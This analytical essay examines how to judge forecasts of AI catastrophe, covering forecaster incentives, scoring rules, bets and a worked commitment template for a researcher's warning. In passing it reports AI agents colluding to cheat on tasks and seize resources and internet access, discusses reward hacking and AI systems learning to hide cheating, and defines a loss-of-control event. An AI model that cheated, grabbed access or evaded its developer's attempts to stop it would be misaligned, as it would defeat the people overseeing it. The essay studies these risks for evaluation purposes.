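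Hubinger accepts much of the evidence that Barnett and colleagues rely on. In November 2025 he wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current language models seemed "pretty well aligned" but that he was still very worried about later ones. So they disagree mainly about whether methods that work on today's systems will keep working on much more capable ones. A review in Lawfare identifies three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. We can get evidence on only the third question soon enough for it to help.

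### One incident, two explanations

The break-in at Hugging Face shows why it matters to name a sign in advance. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the publication of the book of the same name, describes groups of AI agents that worked together to cheat on tasks and gain resources and internet access. Christiano thinks the break-in unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't see people as obstacles or aim for complete control.

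Barnett and colleagues could also cite the incident as support for their view. Eight months earlier, they wrote that the most plausible future dangers were those with precedents in existing systems. One of their examples was reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score by cheating. Agents that break into another company while trying to cheat on a test seem to fit that description quite well. People also survived the incident, so they could study it and make corrections.

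The break-in might have helped to settle the argument if either side had said beforehand which kinds of incident would count against it. The results of attempts to correct such behaviour could be more informative. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, told Transformer that safeguards can improve step by step along with the models. Christiano says that when developers penalise cheating, AI systems sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Evidence that penalties make cheating rarer, even when investigators look hard for it, would favour Barnett and colleagues, while evidence that penalties mostly make cheating harder to find would favour the people giving the warnings.

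### What the pattern says about motives

The earlier tests for telling motives apart need anonymous surveys and sealed forecasts, which don't exist for these speakers, but there are some rough substitutes, the clearest of which uses joint statements. Datta notes that Yudkowsky and Soares signed the 2023 statement even though they thought it a severe understatement. This is what one would expect if the drafters wanted as many names as possible. The statement's vagueness is therefore very weak evidence of any signatory's concern for reputation.

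The change in Soares's own statements is harder to interpret. The book he wrote with Yudkowsky in 2025 gives no date in its central claim, but a year later, speaking for himself, he gave odds for the next ten years. Perhaps the two men didn't agree on a date, or perhaps the events of 2026 changed his mind. All five warnings with deadlines come from September 2026 or later. If people became more exact because they thought the danger was closer and better understood, that would fit honest uncertainty better than a wish to avoid a test, because a near deadline leaves the least time for a prediction to come true.

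Yudkowsky once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", and Shariatmadari (2025) reminded readers of it fifteen years after that date in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*. The embarrassment may have taught Yudkowsky to leave out dates, but he would also leave them out if he sincerely thinks that the end is easier to predict than the timing. Shariatmadari himself points out that someone can make repeated false predictions of doom and still be right in the end.

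Coxon's post contains the only direct claim about reputation. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If this is accurate, some people in the industry understate their fears in public to protect their reputations, which fits the basic theory's prediction of too few alarms. But he named nobody, and he may have misjudged their reasons, since an executive might also speak carefully to avoid alarming customers or to stop a colleague's remark from becoming company policy.

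The same tests apply to people giving reassurance. Barnett and colleagues are specific about what their opponents fail to predict, but much less so about their own promise that people will be able to "observe problems, iterate, and course-correct". They don't say how soon corrections must work, or how many failures would show that the method had stopped working, so almost any incident short of a catastrophe can count as a problem that people observed in time. They make a very similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares.

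Concern for reputation is an especially poor explanation for why a reassurance about extinction lacks a date. If an expert says that AI won't wipe out humanity by 2036 and she is wrong, nobody will be left to judge her, so the date can't embarrass her. Adding a date to his 5–8 per cent would not have exposed Dalrymple to this kind of embarrassment. He may not have thought a date necessary, and people who warn of extinction sometimes leave out dates for the same reason.

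## Judge and design a commitment to precise AI forecasts

A safety researcher who puts the chance of disaster at 20 per cent within a year sounds better informed than one who says only that AI is dangerous, and may well be. But anyone can name a date and a number, and some people have good reason to do so even if they know very little.

### What an exact forecast can mean

A forecaster may be precise because she has little reputation to lose. In the port strike example, dated warnings come true 60 per cent of the time for informed forecasters and 20 per cent for the others. If the audience gives an unknown forecaster a 10 per cent chance of being informed, a hit raises that reputation to 25 per cent and a miss lowers it to about 5 per cent. An admired forecaster who starts at 90 per cent would rise to 96 or fall to 82. If journalists quote anyone with a reputation above 20 per cent, an unknown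 forecaster who knows nothing about the port has a one-in-five chance of being quoted if she names a date, and no chance if she doesn't. Naming a date doesn't improve the admired forecaster's chance of being quoted, because journalists will quote her anyway.

She may also be competing for attention. Ottaviani and Sørensen analyse a contest with a very large number of forecasters, in which those who turn out to be exactly right share a prize. Each forecaster wants a good chance of being right but few others who are right with her, so she chooses the figure that maximises

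chance that the figure is right / number of forecasters who would also have named it

In the earlier inflation example, everyone expects 2 per cent, one forecaster's evidence points to 4, and her honest forecast is 3. If she moves slightly above 3, she loses almost no chance of being right, because a bell curve is nearly flat at its top. But fewer rivals name figures further from 2, so she would share the prize with fewer people. The others exaggerate for the same reason, which spreads them out and reduces what each can gain by going further. If a forecaster's evidence is k times as reliable as the common expectation, the weights she gives it are

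honest weight = k / (1 + k)
contest weight = (√(k² + 4k) − k) / 2

If her evidence and the common expectation are equally reliable, k is 1 and the contest weight is 0.62, so she announces 3.24. If her evidence is only a hundredth as reliable, she should give it a weight of 0.01 but gives it nearly 0.1. Forecasters with the weakest evidence therefore exaggerate it the most. Those with no evidence of their own choose at random, in proportion to the common prior, so a few will announce 5 per cent without any special reason to believe it. The *BusinessWeek* forecasters should have given their evidence a weight of 0.13. They gave it 0.27, slightly less than the 0.32 this formula predicts.

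A reader who knows the rules of the contest can work back from 3.24 to the evidence of 4, so exaggeration, unlike a coarse message, doesn't destroy information. But nobody publishes the rules by which AI forecasters compete for attention, so a reader who sees someone predict a takeover in 2029 doesn't know how much to adjust for exaggeration.

A forecaster can have a reason to exaggerate even without rivals. *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models a manager who adjusts an investment over time and wants to look like a fast learner. Someone with better evidence revises her view more in response to it. Suppose everyone expects an AI milestone in 2050, and new evidence points to 2030. A researcher with reliable evidence might move to 2038, and one with poor evidence only to 2046. If the audience can't check the answer for years, it may take a large move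 as a sign of ability, so both researchers have a reason to move further than they should. Later the incentive reverses. A large change would then suggest that a researcher's earlier evidence was poor, so she sticks too closely to her old forecast.

Studies of age seem to show the opposite pattern. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite Lamont, who found that older forecasters deviate more from the consensus, and Chevalier and Ellison, who found that older fund managers follow bolder strategies. But a forecaster who refuses to revise will also deviate more when the consensus shifts, so Lamont's finding doesn't rule out stubbornness.

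### When a correct prediction is a bad sign

Overconfidence is the hardest explanation to rule out, because a correct prediction can make an overconfident forecaster look skilled. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that someone who correctly predicts an extreme event may be a worse forecaster than someone who missed it. People who overreact to weak evidence make more extreme predictions, so they make many of the extreme predictions that come true.

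Suppose markets crash in 5 years out of 100. A careful forecaster predicts one crash in five and raises a false alarm in 0.5 per cent of years without a crash. An excitable one predicts three crashes in five but raises a false alarm in 30 per cent of years without one. If the two kinds are equally common, three-quarters of the people who predicted a given crash will be excitable. But the excitable forecaster is wrong in about 30 years out of 100, and the careful one in fewer than 5. A reader who could see all their predictions of a crash could easily tell them apart, because the careful forecaster's come true 68 per cent of the time and the excitable one's less than 10 per cent.

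Denrell and Fang tested the idea in two laboratory experiments and on the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists. *That guy who called the big one?* reports that they used predictions from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted a prediction as extreme if it was 20 per cent above or below the average. The analyst with the most correct extreme predictions had "by far, the worst forecasting record". Denrell said in a 2013 interview, *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, that the people closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* reports Fang's worry that "forecasters of the year" awards may go to "a procession of cranks".

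Three years is a short period, though, and average accuracy isn't always the right standard. In the example, the excitable forecaster correctly predicts two more crashes per century than the careful one and raises about 28 more false alarms. An investor who loses more than 14 times as much from an unexpected crash as from a false alarm should prefer the excitable forecaster. People who worry about extinction would say the ratio is far higher.

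Audiences make the problem worse when they compare forecasts only after disasters. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated a perfect forecaster, who knew everything that could be known in advance, and an "extremist", who knew the same but always added a large constant to her forecast. Over 10,000 trials, the average squared error was 0.67 for the perfect forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. But in the trials with the highest 5 per cent of outcomes, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against the perfect forecaster's 2.12.

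Lerch and colleagues mention the Italian scientists who stood trial for not warning the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. A court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison in 2012, but the scientists were finally cleared in 2015. If courts and newspapers examine forecasts only after an earthquake, a seismologist can protect herself by predicting one every week. To remove this incentive, an evaluator can group forecasts by what the forecaster said instead of by what happened, as the calibration test does.

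### A judge who rewards extreme claims

An audience can be right to favour bold speakers. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, a judge has to choose between an expert who knows the answer exactly and a quack who knows nothing. Suppose the answer is a number from 0 to 100, with every number equally likely, and the judge has her own rough estimate that is never more than 25 away from the truth. A speaker whose number is more than 25 from her estimate must be the quack, but if both numbers are within 25, she can't tell which speaker is the expert.

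If she tossed a coin in such cases, the quack would do best to say 50, because a number in the middle is most likely to fit her reading. In the equilibrium that is best for her, she favours the number further from 50. She chooses it about half the time if it is close to 50, rising to 83 per cent if it is 0 or 100. This offsets the greater risk that her reading will expose an extreme claim, so the quack gains nothing by staying near 50 and picks his number at random. The expert does best to tell the truth, because a false number could only reduce his chance of being chosen. The judge picks the expert 79 per cent of the time, and no other form of debate would let her do better.

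The expert remains truthful in a more general version where neither speaker's knowledge is so extreme, although the less informed speaker then favours moderate answers. In the basic reputation model, the forecaster's reward was the evaluator's belief itself. Here the judge instead has to choose one of the speakers, and when she can't tell them apart, she can choose in a way that keeps the expert honest.

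The judge rewards an extreme claim only if it passes a check against her own information. A television audience has little information about whether AI will take over by 2029, so almost any claim will pass. If the audience still favours the most extreme claim, it rewards boldness without making bluffing riskier.

### Requiring a claim that can fail

Olszewski and Sandroni showed with their urn example that a demand for testable claims won't necessarily expose speakers who know nothing, even if the evaluator can collect data forever. People who complain that warnings of AI catastrophe are unfalsifiable often hope that such a demand would do so.

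Suppose someone tosses a coin every day, and a theory about the coin must always rule out some future sequence of results. A charlatan can write down 20 heads and tails at random and predict that this sequence won't occur over the next 20 days. He can then do the same with a random sequence of 21 for the following 21 days, then 22, and so on. However the coin behaves, the chance that any of these predictions ever fails is about two in a million, even though each of them could. An AI forecaster could likewise make precise predictions that are very unlikely to fail, such as that no takeover will begin in Oslo on the second Tuesday of March 2031.

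*Redeeming Falsifiability?* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion by letting the expert learn more. In a version of its numerical example, a river will either flood next spring or not. One model gives a one-in-three chance of a flood, and another two in three. An insurer pays 280 to anyone who predicts which outcome won't happen, and fines them 600 if it does. A charlatan who assumes the worst can do no better than toss a coin, which gives him an expected fine of 300. That is more than the payment, so he stays away.

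An expert who finds the two models equally plausible would also expect to lose 20. But she can pay 20 for a survey of the mountain snow, which points to the right model three times in four. She can then name an outcome with only a 5-in-12 chance of happening, which lowers her expected fine to 250. She now expects to gain 10, so she accepts. Any payment from 270 to just under 300 would attract experts and deter charlatans.

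The two results differ because of the expert who is hardest to satisfy. Olszewski and Sandroni look for a contract that every expert will accept, whatever she knows. An expert who knows that all outcomes are equally likely faces the same expected fine as a charlatan who guesses at random, so any payment high enough for her is also high enough for him. Whitmeyer and Zhang let her find out more before she names an outcome. The charlatan can't do this, so the payment can be high enough for her but too low for him. The better-designed test that Olszewski and Sandroni proposed is another way to keep him out.

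Whitmeyer and Zhang's solution requires that no single outcome is the least likely one under every model. "AI will not take over the world this week" is a safe claim under almost any theory, so an expert or a charlatan could make it without learning anything. The solution also depends on the charlatan being very cautious. A man wrongly convinced that the river will flood would gladly accept the insurer's terms. Whitmeyer and Zhang can deal with a charlatan who has definite beliefs, but only if whoever writes the contract knows those beliefs and can set a different fine for each outcome.

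Silva (2020), in *An informational Ponzi-scheme*, traces much of the pessimism about testing experts to the habit of judging a test by its worst case. Suppose a forecaster passes if she says rain is more likely than not and it rains, or says it is less likely and it stays dry. In the worst case every day has an even chance of rain, and a real expert passes only half the time, like a fake. If all probabilities of rain are equally common, the real expert passes three times in four and the fake still only half the time. A failure would then raise the chance that she is a fake from 50 to 67 per cent. (Silva gives 75, which seems to be a slip.)

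Silva then shows how a fake might never be found out. People who believe in her tell her what they know, so she can give good advice, and this attracts more people. He suggests that the oracle at Delphi may have worked this way. An AI forecaster in whom many laboratory employees confide could also build an excellent record without better judgement than anyone else. Her forecasts would be worth reading as long as people kept confiding in her.

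### Dating a whole story

AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, gives dates for a chain of developments rather than a single event. Readers can therefore start comparing it with the world long before any catastrophe, although a scenario is harder to score than a forecast.

Suppose a scenario has eight dated steps, and its writers think each one is 80 per cent likely to happen on time if the earlier ones did. By their own estimate, the whole scenario has only a 17 per cent chance of happening on schedule, though it may still be the most likely one. One late step therefore doesn't refute them, and six correct steps are only weak evidence in their favour if sceptics expected those six as well. Settling the argument would require knowing what odds the writers and the sceptics gave each step beforehand.

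Readers can also grade a scenario by its speed. If steps due after 6, 12 and 18 months arrive after 9, 18 and 27, events are moving at two-thirds of the predicted pace, and an ending due after 30 months moves to 45. This method gives the writers credit for the right order but marks them down for the delay. The new end date is right only if the later steps slip in the same proportion, which is doubtful if the scenario has AI systems speeding up AI research, since the pace is then supposed to change.

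Revised dates are also easy to misread. A forecaster is sometimes right to keep moving her date into the future, though critics like to mock this. Suppose a milestone behaves like the radioactive atom described earlier, with a half-life of four years. In 2026 a forecaster rightly gives it a 50 per cent chance of happening by 2030. If it hasn't happened by 2028, she should move her even-odds date to 2032 and cut her figure for 2030 to 29 per cent, although she has learned only that two years have passed without it. A reader can judge her revisions better by following her probability for one fixed deadline. Over many such forecasts, the gradual falls should be balanced by sudden rises to 100 per cent when events happen. If there are too few rises, she has been raising false alarms.

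A reader who knows only the scenario's title and the AI Futures Project's forecast of November 2026, both of which mention 2027, can't tell whether the group kept the same view throughout or moved away from it and came back. That history matters because, as Prendergast and Stole argue, some forecasters change their minds too much and others too little. A public record of every revision, with the evidence behind each, would help readers tell which a forecaster is doing.

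### Bets that pay the warner first

In Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky, the doubter pays first, so the bet works like a loan. At the real interest rate of 5.5 per cent that Caplan mentioned, a person who borrowed $100 would owe about $200, adjusted for inflation, after thirteen years.

If both sides could earn 2 per cent a year above inflation elsewhere, the borrower gains on average if the chance of catastrophe within thirteen years is above 35 per cent, and the lender gains if it is below. But if the lender thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the borrower won't repay him even if the world survives, he should lend only if he puts the risk of catastrophe below 28 per cent.

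The same calculation converts any forecast into a maximum interest rate. Over ten years, someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent should be willing to borrow on these terms at up to 3.1 per cent a year above inflation, and someone who puts it at 50 per cent at up to 9.3 per cent. Those risks are the lowest consistent with what Hubinger and Soares, respectively, have said, so an offer at 6 per cent would appeal to Soares but might not to Hubinger. A reader could learn more from the rates each of them accepted than from the phrase "more than 10 per cent".

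Accepting the bet is weaker evidence that the borrower expects a catastrophe if he needs money. Someone whose only alternative is a loan at 8 per cent above inflation should take the $100 even if he thinks the world is perfectly safe. A small bet is also weaker evidence, because $100 is very little compared with the attention a well-known campaigner gets from a public wager. Both sides may be betting mainly to show that they are serious.

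Extinction is at least an unambiguous outcome to bet on. If the bet were about an AI takeover, as Christiano defines it, the survivors might disagree about whether they could still have stopped the machines.

### Making a useful commitment

In this hypothetical example, a researcher has said only that "AI could slip out of human control", and an institute wants to know how seriously to take her. They could turn her warning into a commitment in six steps. The numbers below are invented.

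The researcher begins by defining the event so that two strangers could agree on whether it had happened. The definition should also cover only one event. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), forecasts about AI and the economy unavoidably combine what AI systems will be able to do with how widely people will use them, and a forecaster can be right about one and wrong about the other. "Slip out of human control" also combines several things: an AI's ability to evade control, its tendency to try, and the failure of the people who are supposed to stop it. She might give separate odds for each.

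Then she gives odds for several dates, including the chance that the event never happens. She should be suspicious of a narrow range. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) describes an analysis of economic forecasters who left too much room for error when looking less than a year ahead, but too little at one to two years. Halperin and Mazlish studied average forecasts from 89 countries and found that unusually high forecasts tend to be too high, unusually low ones tend to be too low, and forecasts for two or more years ahead change too much in response to news. People have decades of data on familiar quantities such as growth, so there is little reason to expect a researcher to do better with a kind of event that has never happened.

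The main event may be years away or leave nobody to judge the forecast, so she also needs to forecast nearer events. The best are those on which she and a well-informed sceptic disagree most, such as an event to which she gives 60 per cent and he gives 20. An event that both already expect won't help to distinguish their views, even if it is alarming. The institute should choose the events from a list that both have seen.

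This step also matters because other methods are weak. Wright's *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* reviews expert judgement, statistical forecasting, prediction markets and the Delphi method (in which experts revise their answers after seeing one another's), and finds fundamental weaknesses in all of them. A market price or a panel's average can't replace evidence that arrives early enough to use.

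The institute and the researcher must also agree on a judge and a payment. Suppose her fee falls with the square of the gap between her stated probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If she believes the chance is 30 per cent, her expected penalty is 0.21 if she states 30 per cent and 0.25 if she states 10 or 50. She therefore expects to earn the most by stating what she believes. The institute should pay her for her own score instead of giving a prize to the best forecaster, because a prize would bring back the incentive to exaggerate. It should also score every forecast, including those for years in which nothing happens. For a catastrophe that would leave nobody to pay or be paid, it could offer her an advance like Caplan's.

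She should publish updates on fixed days, whether or not she has changed her mind. Otherwise she could announce only the changes that made her look perceptive. Each update should repeat the original deadlines, for the reason given above.

Finally, the institute asks other specialists whether the available evidence could narrow down the date at all. This is the difficulty check from Backus and Little's model, and it can be done before the event. If the specialists independently say that no one could do better than "some time in the next thirty years", the researcher's wide range isn't a sign of evasion, and a colleague who names a single year needs to justify that precision. The table shows the completed commitment, made at the end of 2026, and how each part could fail.

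| Step | What the researcher commits to | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Define the event | An AI system runs for seven days on computers outside its developer's control, after the developer has tried to stop it | The developer keeps the incident secret, or denies having tried to stop the system |
| Give odds for several dates | 15% by the end of 2027, 30% by the end of 2028, 45% by the end of 2030, 55% later or never | She invents figures to fill in the form |
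| Choose nearer events | Five events due by the end of 2028, each of which she rates at 60% and a named sceptic at 20% | All five have a single cause, or none has much to do with losing control |
| Fix the judge and the stakes | Three outsiders accepted by both sides; a fee that depends on her squared error | The judges can't see company records, or the fee is trivial beside the publicity |
| Publish revisions | New odds for the same deadlines every January and July, with reasons | She follows her colleagues' opinions, or changes too little because she doesn't want to admit an error |
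| Ask whether anyone could know the timing | Five specialists from opposing camps answer separately at the start | They share a mistaken assumption, or protect a friend |

Suppose an official at the institute starts out evenly split between the researcher's odds and the sceptic's, and the five nearer events are independent. His confidence in her odds should rise to 87 per cent if three of the events happen by the end of 2028, and fall to 16 per cent if only one does. By contrast, a decade without extinction would have moved a listener who was evenly split over Hubinger's forecast by only three points. But the official would learn only whose judgement to trust about those five events. He would still need an argument connecting them to a loss of control, and the sceptic could reject it.
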